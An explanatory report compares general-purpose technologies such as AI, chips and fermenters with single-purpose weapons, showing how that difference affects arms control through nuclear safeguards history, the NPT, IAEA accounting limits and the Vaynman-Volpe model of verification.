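# How general-purpose technologies differ from single-purpose weapons in arms control and proliferation

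## What makes a technology single-purpose or general-purpose?

General-purpose technologies and single-purpose weapons pose different problems for governments that want to control dangerous capabilities. A nuclear warhead is a single-purpose weapon, a finished device whose only significant use is destruction. Electricity is the usual textbook example of a general-purpose technology, meaning one that people use across much of the economy, that keeps improving and that makes further inventions possible. One of those inventions, the electric motor, can drive a washing machine, a hospital ventilator, a lathe or a submarine. Governments have tried to limit warheads for some eighty years, but no treaty limits electric motors as such, and few people have asked for one. Biotechnology, computing and artificial intelligence (AI) are much more like the motor than the warhead, but each has a few uses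 that could do great harm. The dispute over how to govern them depends heavily on how closely they resemble the motor.

Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, a study of how technology shapes arms agreements, define a weapon as an object for injuring enemy personnel or damaging enemy equipment, and they include network attack tools as well as explosives. Arms control means agreed limits between states on having, making, deploying or using weapons. These limits may ban a weapon, cap its numbers or restrict its use in war. They need not be treaties, and *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), from the Washington think tank CNAS, includes tacit understandings that produce mutual restraint. Nonproliferation covers measures to stop a weapon or dangerous capability from reaching more states or groups. Diffusion is the ordinary spread of a technology through trade, copying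 and learning, whether or not anybody is trying to arm. Verification means gathering and judging evidence on whether a party is keeping an agreement, for instance through on-site inspectors or satellites.

An item is dual-use if it has both civilian and military uses. The European Union's export rules apply the term to goods, software and technology, according to EUR-Lex's *Dual-use export controls*.

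### The economists' three marks

The concept of a general-purpose technology comes from the economics of growth. In a 1995 paper on whether such technologies were "engines of growth", Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg described them as technologies that many sectors use, that improve steadily over a long period, and that prompt further invention in the sectors that adopt them.

A technology needs more than wide use to be general-purpose, as *Generative AI at the Crossroads* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2025) explains by comparing the light bulb with the dynamo. Almost every workplace came to need light bulbs, and productivity rose as they spread, but the direct gain stopped once the market was saturated. The dynamo, which generates electric current, had longer-lasting effects. Factories had until then carried power from a steam engine to each machine through shafts and belts. Electricity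 let owners put a motor in every machine and rearrange the floor to suit the work, and the new layout was itself an invention that brought further gains.

Richard Lipsey, Kenneth Carlaw and Clifford Bekar refined the criteria for general-purpose technologies in their 2005 book *Economic Transformations* and restated them in a later review, *General Purpose Technologies in Theory, Application and Controversy*. They define these technologies by their characteristics, not by their measured effect on growth. Lasers qualify under this definition, although they fitted into the existing economy so easily that they caused no great upheaval. Lipsey, Carlaw and Bekar also require that a technology have no close substitutes, which excludes the felt-tipped pen, an example that the historian Alexander Field had raised against the concept. They expect a general-purpose technology to start out crude, with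 a narrow range of uses.

Bekar and his co-authors count a technology with only one generic function as general-purpose if people use it throughout the economy. Their examples include the railway, the printing press and the three-masted sailing ship. Mokyr (2006), reviewing *Economic Transformations*, objected that a ship only moves things, and that he could not see why the list should include the engine and the wheel but not the ball-bearing and the pulley. His complaint is fair as economics, and Bekar and his co-authors concede that general-purpose technologies differ from others only in degree. Lipsey and Carlaw counted 24 of them in all of history, according to Wikipedia's *General-purpose technology*; other economists admit two or three since the Industrial Revolution. The exact number matters little for arms control. It matters more not to confuse two senses of "single", since a railway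 does one job for nearly everybody, while a warhead's one job is destruction.

AI fits the economists' description fairly well. Horowitz (2018) argued in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* that it resembled the combustion engine or electricity more than any specific weapon. Baily and his co-authors find all three marks in generative AI, the kind that produces text, images or computer code, and add that it also makes research itself more efficient, as the microscope did. *How Organizations Use AI* (Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) provides direct evidence on breadth of use, classifying about 8.7 million workplace messages to ChatGPT from 973 organisations, six months after each had adopted it. Writing, communication and pulling information together were the most common tasks, but employees also used the system for planning, data analysis, legal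 work and finance. The researchers work for OpenAI, which sells ChatGPT, or were its paid contractors, and their sample contains only customers. Their data measure the first mark, breadth of use, within office work, but not whether AI leads to further invention.

### Where civilian use ends along a production chain

The terms "single-purpose" and "general-purpose" describe an item at a particular stage of production rather than a whole technology. Uranium ore, for example, contains uranium that is about 0.7 per cent uranium-235, the form that splits readily. Enrichment plants raise that share, usually to between 3 and 5 per cent for power-station fuel. At 20 per cent the material counts as highly enriched, and bomb designers generally want about 90 per cent. Highly enriched uranium has a few uses other than explosions, such as fuelling some research reactors and American and British submarines.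 Once engineers have shaped the metal into a core and surrounded it with explosives, it has no civilian use.

Vaynman and Volpe point out that civilian and military nuclear programmes overlap until the final stage of building the weapon. A plant that enriches reactor fuel can also enrich uranium for a bomb. They quote a 1963 American intelligence estimate that the other route to a bomb, through plutonium from reactors, was in its early stages "scarcely distinguishable from a purely peaceful program". Weapons material can also be converted to civilian use, as when Russia diluted 500 tonnes of highly enriched uranium from its weapons programme between 1993 and 2013 and American power stations burned the result as fuel. Still, there is little civilian demand for highly enriched uranium, which every uranium bomb needs and which is made well before the warhead. Inspectors can therefore focus on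 this material, as they do under the accounting and inspection system known as safeguards.

Biological equipment and agents have civilian uses up to the point where somebody prepares an agent for release as a weapon. Drug companies use fermenters, which are tanks for growing microbes under controlled conditions, to make vaccines and insulin, and food companies use them to make enzymes and yeast. A weapons programme could grow a disease agent in the same tank. The agents themselves also have civilian uses. Doctors inject tiny doses of botulinum toxin, one of the most poisonous substances known, to relax muscles in spasm, and many vaccine makers have to grow the germ they want to protect people against. Before an agent is prepared for release, a vaccine batch and a weapons batch may differ mainly in quantity and in what the owner intends.

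In computing, the civilian part of the chain is even longer. A processor that suits video games or weather forecasting may also suit AI, and a developer uses many thousands of these chips to train a model, which is a very large file of numbers. A farmer could use an image-recognition model to count cattle, and an army might use the same model to identify vehicles from an armed drone, whose explosive charge may be its only part with no civilian counterpart.

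Vaynman and Volpe exclude microprocessors and electricity from their list of armament technologies because they don't count a component or an aid to performance as an arm. *The Path of Most Resistance* (Dumbacher, 2025) treats AI as information technology, which has a military effect only when somebody connects it to hardware or infrastructure. *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (AI Frontiers, 2025) says of AI, "It's not a weapon at all." That claim is too strong if network attack tools are weapons, as they are under Vaynman and Volpe's definition, because a model that someone has set to break into networks can then be part of a weapon without a drone or a bomb. The model is still general-purpose, because the same file can also do accounting.

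The chains also show that the familiar contrast between warheads and AI is slightly unfair, because warheads are the last link in one chain and AI is a middle link in another. Comparing nuclear technology with AI is fairer, and leaves a smaller difference. Splitting the atom is not inherently a weapon, as AI Frontiers' article acknowledges, but weapons are its most consequential application in world politics, and nuclear power supplies less than a tenth of the world's energy. Vaynman and Volpe likewise class nuclear technology as niche because it does a small number of important things, at high cost, mostly in places separate from other activities.

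### A scale, and why "dual-use" does not supply it

The table orders eight items roughly from the most single-purpose to the most general.

| Item | Significant uses other than as a weapon | What an attacker must still add |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear warhead | None | A means of delivery |
| Landmine | None | Nothing |
| Rifle | Hunting and sport | Ammunition |
| Long-range rocket | Launching satellites and spacecraft | A warhead |
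| Fermenter | Vaccines, medicines, food | A dangerous agent and a way to release it |
| Drone | Filming, surveying, farming, delivery | Usually an explosive |
| Chip | Almost every electronic product | Software and a complete machine |
| AI model | Writing, programming, research, analysis and much else | Access to a network, a weapon or a person who will act on its output |

Items further down the list usually have more uses and are further removed from the damage, but there are exceptions. A rifle has legitimate civilian uses but needs only a cartridge to kill. A rocket cannot destroy a city without a warhead, yet it has fewer peaceful uses than a cheap drone. The order of the middle rows is debatable, and ranking whole technologies instead of individual items would change it. For example, a fermenter is a fairly specialised vessel, while biotechnology as a whole is used in medicine, farming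 and industry.

The term "dual-use" cannot sort the eight rows because it describes six of them. Almost all technology is dual-use to some degree, as Vaynman and Volpe observe, and every modern arms control deal has limited something with at least a little civilian value. A comparison chart in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) lists both nuclear weapons and AI as dual-use, but only AI as general-purpose. In *Engines of power*, a study of how electricity changed armies and navies, Ding and Dafoe write that all general-purpose technologies are dual-use, but many dual-use technologies are not general-purpose. Their example is the aircraft engine, which has both civilian and military buyers and has improved for a century, but powers little other than aircraft. Computers changed targeting, logistics, codebreaking and many other military tasks, so people speak of the computerisation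 of armed forces but have no comparable word for aircraft engines.

Classifying technologies only as dual-use or not also hides differences that matter to negotiators. Armoured vehicles and nuclear reactors both count as dual-use, but a tank is easy to tell from a bank's security van, while a reactor's purpose may be unclear even up close. Vaynman and Volpe therefore replace the label with two measures, distinguishability and integration. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell military use from civilian use, and integration is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology.

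### How a technology changes place

A technology can become more or less general-purpose over time. Bekar and colleagues say that the electronic computer was clearly not a general-purpose technology in 1950 and clearly was one by 1990, with no single date at which it became one. The change can also go the other way, as with the Victorian steam engine, which once drove much of industry but was later limited to specialised uses. Some candidates never become general-purpose. Hydrogen fuel cells had much of the necessary potential, according to Bekar and colleagues, but engineers could not make them efficient enough for wide adoption.

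Atomic energy is the most important case for arms control, because in the 1950s many officials and engineers expected it to do far more than generate electricity. The United States spent about a billion dollars between 1946 and 1961 trying to build a nuclear-powered aircraft, until President Kennedy cancelled the work. Project Plowshare, which the US Atomic Energy Commission began in 1957, sought civilian uses for nuclear explosions. Its planners proposed to blast out a harbour in Alaska and a sea-level canal across Central America, and later to free natural gas from rock deep underground. The 1962 Sedan test blasted a crater about 390 metres wide and 100 metres deep in the Nevada desert, but it also spread fallout far beyond the site. The gas experiments produced radioactive gas that no utility wanted to sell, and the programme ended in 1977 without digging a canal or a harbour.

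While those hopes lasted, a nuclear explosive was not obviously a single-purpose device. The Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty of 1968 promised members without nuclear weapons a share in any benefits of peaceful nuclear explosions. India, which had not joined the treaty, set off a nuclear device beneath the Rajasthan desert in May 1974 and called it a peaceful nuclear explosion. No one could disprove that description from the physics alone, because a charge that can move earth can also destroy a city. Raja Ramanna, who had led the scientific team, said in 1997 that it had been a bomb. The warhead is at the single-purpose end of the scale partly because of its design and partly because people looked hard for other uses and gave up the ones they found as too expensive or too contaminating.

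A technology's place on the scale from single-purpose to general-purpose affects what a treaty can forbid. States can outlaw landmines by name, but a ban on chips would shut hospitals and banks. It also affects what inspectors can check. A hidden warhead is proof of a violation, but a fermenter has civilian uses, so inspectors who find one must still establish what it is for. A technology with millions of paying customers spreads through ordinary commerce, without the need for a weapons programme. A warhead does its damage by exploding, whereas a general-purpose technology can do damage through any of its uses, including uses by people who meant no harm.

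## How are nuclear weapons controlled when reactors have civilian uses?

Governments control nuclear weapons mainly by tracking where fissile material is and who can make more of it. Every nuclear weapon needs this material, which is either highly enriched uranium or plutonium chemically separated from used reactor fuel. Controls apply at this early stage because a treaty that banned only finished warheads would be easy to evade. A state could make all the parts and assemble the bomb later.

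Fissile material is unusually well suited to control. No one has found a substitute for it, and making it is the hardest part of building a bomb. More than four-fifths of the spending on the Manhattan Project, the American wartime bomb programme, went on the plants that produced it. Because it is a physical substance, inspectors can weigh it, and stealing it reduces the owner's stock, whereas copying a computer file leaves the original in place. Civilian industry also needs little of it, although plutonium is a partial exception. A few countries, including France and Japan, have separated tonnes of plutonium from used fuel to reuse in reactors, and their separation plants are the hardest for inspectors to monitor.

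### The 1946 plan for international ownership

American officials were looking for a point of control within months of Hiroshima. Dean Acheson, then Under Secretary of State, chaired a committee on the subject. It appointed a board of consultants led by David Lilienthal, head of the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public power agency. Robert Oppenheimer was the board's physicist.

*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (1946) began with uranium, which it described as the only natural substance that can sustain a chain reaction. Rich deposits occur only under special geological conditions, and the metal then had few commercial uses. According to the report, control would have been far harder if clay or iron could also sustain a chain reaction.

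The Acheson-Lilienthal report classified an activity as dangerous if it solved one of the three main problems of making a weapon: getting the raw material, producing enough plutonium or uranium-235 of suitable quality, and turning these into an explosive. Uranium mining, enrichment, plutonium production and research on atomic explosives were therefore all dangerous, although none of them yields a bomb by itself. The report classified small research reactors and radioactive tracers for medicine as safe. With some supervision, so were power reactors that ran on "denatured" fuel, meaning fissile material diluted with other isotopes of the same element to make it unsuitable as an explosive. A state that seized the fuel from one of these reactors might need two or three years to make a few weapons. However, the safe reactors depended on dangerous ones to make their fuel, and the report estimated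 that the dangerous reactors would have to generate about one kilowatt for every kilowatt the safe ones generated.

Denaturing proved a weaker barrier than the board had hoped. Diluted uranium must be enriched further before it can explode, but inspectors now treat almost all plutonium as usable in a bomb. The board had expected such changes, and wrote in *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* that the line between dangerous and safe "will not stay fixed".

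Its members did not believe that inspectors alone could police rival nations, so they proposed an international authority that would own and run every dangerous activity and leave the safe ones to governments and companies. Ownership would have made cheating much easier to recognise. If only the authority could lawfully enrich uranium, an enrichment plant in anyone else's hands would be a violation, and inspectors would not have to work out what it was for.

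Bernard Baruch, President Truman's negotiator, took this scheme to the United Nations in June 1946. His speech setting out *The Baruch Plan* (1946) added swift punishment for violators, which no great power could veto. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stock only once the control system was working. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed banning nuclear weapons first and setting up enforcement afterwards, and he rejected any loss of the veto. The Soviet Union would have had to admit foreign surveyors while America still had its bombs under Baruch's plan, whereas Gromyko's would have disarmed America before anybody could check on the Soviet Union.

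The UN's Atomic Energy Commission endorsed Baruch's proposals on 31 December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but they could not be adopted over a Soviet veto in the Security Council. Better drafting would probably not have saved the plan. The board had identified the right material to control, but neither government would trust the other for long enough to let anyone control it. Stalin had begun a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, according to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, which draws on his personal papers. Gromyko said some forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given it up. Washington was hardly more flexible. American officials disagreed about the veto but never considered concessions on the overall scheme, according to the US Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*.

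### The bargain of 1968

The diplomats who wrote the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty of 1968 gave up on international ownership and instead let governments and companies keep their plants, subject to international inspection. The treaty recognises five nuclear-weapon states, those that had exploded a device before 1967: the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China. Every other member promises not to acquire nuclear weapons and accepts inspection of all its nuclear material. In return, these members may use civilian nuclear technology, and Article VI commits all parties to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. *Disarmament by Replacement* (Williams, 2026) warns that the treaty could weaken or collapse if the United States does not disarm, but also that if it does, allies that had relied on American protection might build weapons of their own.

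The 1946 Acheson-Lilienthal Report proposed keeping several activities out of national hands, including uranium enrichment and plutonium separation. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty allows its members to do both, as long as they declare the work and use it peacefully. A state can therefore lawfully acquire latency, the ability to build a weapon quickly because it already has the civilian technology. It can also leave the treaty on three months' notice.

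### From declaration to inspection

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects civilian nuclear programs. A state first declares how much nuclear material it has and where, and describes the design of each nuclear plant. Inspectors then compare the drawings with the building. At Rokkasho, a large plant in northern Japan that extracts plutonium from used fuel, inspectors recorded pipes and cell walls with a laser scanner so that they could detect later changes. Ehinger and Johnson (2009), in *Lessons Learned in International Safeguards*, report that the IAEA helped calibrate the most important of the plant's hundreds of vessels, just under 100 of them.

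Nuclear material accounting works much like a shop's stocktaking. The operator takes the opening stock, adds receipts, subtracts shipments and compares the result with what is there. Inspectors call any difference "material unaccounted for". Between visits, seals on containers and cameras in storage halls show whether anyone has moved material, so inspectors don't have to measure it all again.

Inspectors count fuel assemblies, check accounting records and send samples to a laboratory. They look for deceptions listed in the IAEA's 2022 safeguards glossary, such as replacing real fuel assemblies with dummies, overstating the plutonium in waste, or borrowing material from another site until the inspectors have left. States tolerate these inspections partly because nuclear plants are few and separate from the rest of the economy.

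The International Atomic Energy Agency decides how closely to inspect using the "significant quantity", roughly the amount of material at which it cannot rule out that someone could make a bomb. *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran And Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?* (Lyman 2005) sets out the agency's traditional deadlines for detecting a loss. These roughly match the time a state would need to turn each material into metal bomb parts.

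| Material | Significant quantity | Time needed to make bomb parts | Goal for detecting a loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | 7–10 days from metal, 1–3 weeks from compounds | 1 month |
| Highly enriched uranium | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days from metal, 1–3 weeks from compounds | 1 month |
| Plutonium in used fuel | 8 kg | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Natural or low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | 1 year |

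A bomb can be made with less plutonium than the 8 kilograms the IAEA uses as its "significant quantity". Moore (2025) notes in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"* that the US Department of Energy uses 4 kilograms in its own rules. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* reports that the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, argued for cutting the agency's figures for plutonium and highly enriched uranium to about an eighth. One obstacle is money, because the agency is already short of funds and Moore estimates that halving the plutonium figure would require inspections about twice as often.

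### What measurement alone can miss

Inspectors at a big reprocessing plant cannot meet even the 8-kilogram standard by measurement alone. The plant dissolves used fuel in acid to extract the plutonium, which is hard to measure precisely because it flows through pipes and tanks, sticks to equipment and leaks into the waste. If a plant handles 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year, about what Rokkasho's designers intended, and its measurements have an uncertainty of 1 per cent, that uncertainty amounts to 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities. The loss of enough plutonium for ten bombs could therefore look like ordinary measurement error.

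The result is worse under a formal statistical test that treats the 80 kilograms as one standard deviation. If inspectors accept a false alarm in 5 per cent of years without a theft, they must set the alarm at 1.645 standard deviations, or about 132 kilograms. For a theft to trip that alarm 95 per cent of the time, it must exceed the threshold by another 1.645 standard deviations, for a total of 3.29, or about 263 kilograms. Marvin Miller of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology made this calculation for Rokkasho in 1990, and Lyman gives Miller's answer as 246 kilograms, more than thirty significant quantities.

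Operators have lost track of plutonium on this scale. At a fuel factory in Tokai, Japan, the unexplained shortfall had reached about 69 kilograms by 1994, and the main suspected cause was powder stuck inside the equipment. The company spent $100 million removing, cleaning and replacing equipment, and reduced the shortfall to less than 10 kilograms. At Thorp, a British reprocessing plant, a broken feed pipe spilled solution containing about 190 kilograms of plutonium in 2004 and 2005. The accounting staff found the first sign of the leak, but only about eight months after it began. Neither case appears to have involved theft, though a thief could have exploited the same delays.

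More frequent accounting helps considerably. If the plant balances its books every month, only about 667 kilograms pass through between counts, and the same formula gives a smallest detectable loss of about 22 kilograms, which is still nearly three significant quantities. This calculation also leaves out the plutonium held in the pipes and any instrument bias that recurs every month, which a thief could exploit by taking a little at a time.

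Inspectors monitor the movement of plutonium as well as its quantity, because measurements alone leave some uncertainty. Plutonium can leave the building only through a limited number of doors and pipes, which cameras, seals and radiation detectors can cover. According to Ehinger and Johnson, the agency keeps an inspector on every shift at Tokai's reprocessing plant while it is running. Sensors there also track the liquid in the tanks, so that inspectors can compare its movements with the operator's declarations. For large plants such as Rokkasho, experts recommended an on-site laboratory to analyse samples quickly. An insider would have to defeat several of these layers at once to steal plutonium. Lyman is not reassured, because disputes over missing material have dragged on for years while the agency hesitated to call them violations. Surveillance gives good grounds for thinking that no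 plutonium has left, but it does not remove the uncertainty in the measured total.

### Secret plants and the Additional Protocol

Inspectors can apply these methods only to plants they know about. Iraq belonged to the treaty and regularly passed its inspections. After Israel bombed the Osirak reactor near Baghdad in 1981, Iraq greatly expanded its weapons effort and began a secret programme to enrich uranium. Inspectors visited declared buildings at Tuwaitha, the country's main nuclear centre, while weapons scientists worked elsewhere on the same site. The full programme became known only after Iraq's defeat in the 1991 Gulf War.

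The agency responded with the Additional Protocol, a voluntary agreement whose model text dates from 1997. States that adopt it must report on uranium mines, centrifuge manufacture and other activities that the older agreements largely did not cover. Inspectors can visit more places at short notice and swab surfaces for particles of uranium or plutonium. Of the 190 states in which the agency applied safeguards in 2024, 137 had a protocol alongside a comprehensive agreement, according to NEI Magazine's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*. The agency concluded that all nuclear material was in peaceful use in 75 of them, but for 61 others it could conclude this only about the material they had declared.

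*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) found no known major inspection failure where the IAEA's Additional Protocol applied. The older inspection system repeatedly missed secret facilities, though in each case somebody discovered the programme, or the state abandoned it, before it produced a weapon. Inspectors also depend on tips from national intelligence agencies, which have spies and satellites that the IAEA lacks. The protocol's record is encouraging, but it includes only a few known attempts to cheat and would not include any that went undetected.

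### Who has the bomb

Nine states have nuclear weapons: the original five, India, Pakistan, North Korea and Israel, which has never confirmed its arsenal. President Kennedy warned in 1963 that there might be fifteen to twenty-five in the 1970s. South Africa built six bombs and dismantled them before joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991, and Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine sent the Soviet warheads on their soil to Russia during the 1990s. The treaty helped keep the number of nuclear states low, but so did American alliances, which gave West Germany, Japan and South Korea less reason to build bombs.

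Political scientists disagree about whether civilian nuclear aid undermines these efforts. India made the plutonium for its 1974 explosion in a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. Matthew Fuhrmann's 2009 article "Spreading Temptation" compared nuclear cooperation agreements with later weapons programmes and found that states which received civilian help were more likely to start such a programme and to succeed, especially if they faced a security threat. Matthew Kroenig blamed a narrower kind of assistance, namely the supply of enrichment and reprocessing technology, bomb designs and fissile material. In 2017 Nicholas Miller reported that states with nuclear energy programmes had not been significantly more likely to get the bomb, because a civilian programme attracts scrutiny and gives a country more to lose from sanctions. Some governments may have sought civilian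 help because they already wanted a weapon, which would weaken Fuhrmann's case that the aid caused the weapons programmes. Fuhrmann and Miller could both be largely right if civilian aid makes a bomb easier to build but harder to build in secret.

North Korea let inspectors in during 1992, and their samples soon indicated that it had separated plutonium more often than it admitted. A 1994 agreement with the United States froze its plutonium production but collapsed in 2002. North Korea then expelled the inspectors, announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. Other governments had years of warning, but none was prepared to risk a war while Seoul was within range of North Korean artillery.

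### The system in late 2026

Inspecting civilian industry is only part of nuclear arms control. Panda (2026), in *Trust, but P(verify)*, distinguishes the IAEA's work inside states from verification between rivals, who check each other's compliance with agreed limits. New START, the last treaty of the second kind between the United States and Russia, capped each side at 1,550 deployed strategic warheads. It expired in February 2026 without a successor. Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, attributes the failure to extend it mainly to Russia's war in Ukraine and American worry about China's nuclear build-up. Dual use had little to do with it. The two governments let the limits lapse even though warheads and long-range missiles are much easier to define and count than the output of a reprocessing plant.

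The Nonproliferation Treaty remains in force but shows signs of strain. Its members meet every five years or so to review it, and in May 2026 they failed to agree on a closing document for the third conference in a row. Perry World House notes that the chair had cut the draft back to the treaty's most basic principles. Williams writes that the immediate dispute was over Iran, but members have argued for decades about when the nuclear powers should disarm.

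Iran's secret enrichment plant at Natanz became public in 2002. In a 2015 agreement with six world powers, Iran agreed to enrich uranium to no more than 3.67 per cent and to accept unusually close inspection. The United States left the agreement in 2018, and Iran later enriched uranium to 60 per cent, well beyond what its power station needed. The agency estimated that Iran held 440.9 kilograms of this uranium on 13 June 2025, according to EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026). That amount would contain about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities.

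Israel began bombing Iran, and the United States joined the campaign. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reported in November that the strikes had destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be operating, and that Iran had not said what became of the enriched uranium. Iran has not let inspectors back into the bombed sites, and its nuclear facilities were attacked again in the war that began on 28 February 2026. In the quarter before the IAEA's November board meeting, inspectors worked only at the undamaged Bushehr power station.

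Iran declared another enrichment plant, at Isfahan, the day before the bombing started, and inspectors planned to visit it the next day. In November 2026 the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) still did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it held nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Rafael Grossi, the agency's director general, has told the Security Council that Iran is legally obliged to give inspectors access, but he cannot force Iran to grant it.

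Nuclear controls manage a dual-use industry by focusing on fissile material. This is expensive, since it requires resident inspectors, specialised laboratories and plant refits like the one at Tokai, and it still depends on governments being willing to admit inspectors. If a government refuses, bombing can destroy its centrifuges, but in Iran it also left inspectors unable to say where the uranium was.

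## Why can states verify limits on some technologies and not on others?

A government that is keeping an arms agreement may still have good reason to refuse inspectors, because inspectors who can confirm that a base holds no banned weapons may also learn how best to attack it. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that this problem is the main reason states so seldom agree to limit their arms.

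Coe and Vaynman start from the money that arms control could save. The world spent about 2.2 per cent of its output on armed forces in 2016. If two rivals each build a hundred bombers, the balance between them hardly changes and both are poorer, so both would be better off agreeing to build none. Such agreements are usually said to be lacking because each side expects the other to cheat in secret. A state could remove that suspicion by letting its rival inspect whatever it liked, but states rarely do so because the rival would see more than it needed to check compliance.

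### The trade-off between transparency and security

Coe and Vaynman model the problem mathematically with two states. One might arm in secret, and the other watches for this and can respond with sanctions, an attack or an arms build-up of its own. An agreement must give the watching state a good enough chance of detecting cheating to make cheating unattractive, without revealing so much that the watching state would gain more by attacking than by keeping its word. The agreement therefore needs a minimum level of openness for detection but must stay below the level at which an attack becomes worthwhile. If the minimum is above that limit, no agreement can work, even though both states would prefer one to an arms race.

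The minimum depends on how tempting it is to cheat. Leaving out a small adjustment for time, a state in the model will resist the temptation only if

(λ + τ(1 − λ)) × S ≥ λG − k

Here λ is the chance that a secret effort produces the weapon in a given period, and τ is the chance that the other side detects an effort that has not yet succeeded. S is what the two states together gain from the agreement, all of which can go to the state that gives up arming. G is how much better off that state would be with the weapon than under punishment for cheating, and k is the cost of the secret effort. The left-hand side is a cheat's expected loss, and the right-hand side is its expected gain.

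As an invented example, let λ be 10 per cent, G 50 units, k 1 unit and S 8 units. A cheat then expects to gain 10 per cent of 50, less 1, which is 4 units. It loses 8 units if the other side detects the effort or the finished weapon appears, so deterring it requires at least a 50 per cent chance that one of these happens. That means a detection chance of at least about 44 per cent. If inspections endanger the inspected state only when they would detect more than 60 per cent of such efforts, the two states can agree on any level of inspection between those limits. If the weapon were worth 70 units instead of 50, the minimum detection chance would rise to about 72 per cent, and no level of inspection would suit both states.

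If inspections revealed only whether a state was complying, there would be no maximum on how much inspection it could safely accept. In the model, an agreement would then always be possible, however great the temptation to cheat. The underlying obstacle is that the inspecting state cannot convincingly promise to ignore anything else it learns.

In Coe and Vaynman's most striking example, Iraq had suspended its work on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons by 1996, but the United States did not know this. To prove it, Iraq would have had to open the palaces where Saddam Hussein lived and let inspectors question the security office that both concealed weapons work and guarded him. The United States was meanwhile supporting attempts to overthrow him, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. Captured recordings show Saddam's officials discussing the danger that inspections posed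 to the regime. Senior American officials took Iraq's obstruction as a sign that it was hiding weapons. Coe and Vaynman conclude that there would have been no war in 2003 if Iraq had not faced this trade-off between proving it had stopped and protecting the regime. That goes further than their evidence, since a government already trying to remove Saddam might have invaded anyway, but they give a convincing account of why he resisted inspections when he had no weapons to hide.

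### Distinguishability and integration

This trade-off is much worse for some technologies than for others. Vaynman and Volpe explain the variation by how easily a technology's military uses can be told apart from its civilian ones (distinguishability) and how widely the technology is used (integration).

They assess distinguishability by looking at four attributes:

- **Physical properties.** A warship's guns and armour set it apart from a freighter, whereas many disease agents are microscopic.
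- **Development path.** Military and civilian makers may use the same equipment and methods, or quite different ones.
- **Deployment.** Armed forces may keep the military version in distinctive places, such as underground silos on remote ranges.
- **Speed of conversion.** If turning a civilian product into a weapon takes a long time, other states have longer to notice.

When these attributes point in different directions, Vaynman and Volpe weigh them and give the technology a single score, high or low.

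Vaynman and Volpe assess integration by two attributes, which they adapted from the economics of general-purpose technologies. One is the range and variety of uses. The other is marginal cost, the cost of each further unit, which matters because people find more uses for a technology as it gets cheaper. Vaynman and Volpe score military and civilian integration separately. Armies use artillery widely, for example, but civilians use it for little besides setting off avalanches safely.

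Low distinguishability creates a detection problem, because other states must inspect a technology closely to tell whether anyone is cheating. If the technology is also highly integrated, close inspection reveals more about the inspected state, which creates a disclosure problem. Suppose a treaty banned armed drones but allowed civilian ones. Inspectors would have to visit civilian drone factories, where they might see a power system that a commercial competitor would like to copy. They would also learn how many drones the country could build in a war and which factories an enemy should bomb first. The inspected state would run these risks even if it had never built an armed drone.

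The two measures together give four predictions. The table also shows how many historical episodes Vaynman and Volpe place in each cell.

| | Military use is easy to distinguish | Military use is hard to distinguish |
|---|---|---|
| **Few uses** | Best prospects: neither problem is serious (2 episodes) | Modest prospects: states accept intrusive inspection of a narrow part of the technology (6 episodes) |
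| **Many uses** | Modest prospects: states rely on their own intelligence or restrict what inspectors can see (16 episodes) | Worst prospects: a "dead zone" in which states reject most forms of agreement (5 episodes) |

To test these predictions, Vaynman and Volpe listed every technology that states have armed themselves with in the modern era, from artillery and torpedoes to cyber weapons, and counted 24. Five of them (firearms, rockets, drones, biological technology and space technology) changed so much that they counted each as two episodes, for a total of 29. They checked this list against the text of every arms control agreement from 1816 to 2010 to make sure it included everything that states had limited. They wrote a case study of each episode and graded how well its outcome fitted the prediction. They judged that 23 episodes strongly support the theory, one supports it moderately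 and five are neutral.

### Missiles, satellites, reactors and battleships

Long-range missiles became easier to limit as they became easier to distinguish from space rockets. At first the two were the same machines. A modified Soviet missile launched Sputnik, the first satellite, in 1957, and the United States used modified Atlas missiles to launch its early Mercury space capsules. In 1964 the United States proposed a freeze on both sides' missiles and bombers. Inspectors would have had to monitor the production of space rockets and examine each one before launch, in case the Soviet Union was stockpiling missiles and calling them space rockets. The Soviet Union refused. Vaynman and Volpe found that American officials privately doubted their own proposal, because Soviet inspectors might learn how American warheads worked.

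By about 1970 missiles and space rockets looked different from each other. Missiles sat in hardened silos, ready to fire at short notice in any weather. Space rockets had grown larger, and crews spent days preparing them on open launch pads. An American intelligence estimate of 1962 had stressed that the Soviet military and space programmes used the same rockets and launch sites, but analysts writing in 1971 could easily tell the two programmes apart. In the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) of the 1970s, the United States stopped asking for inspections. The two governments agreed in 1972 to freeze their numbers of missile launchers, and each used satellites to check on the other.

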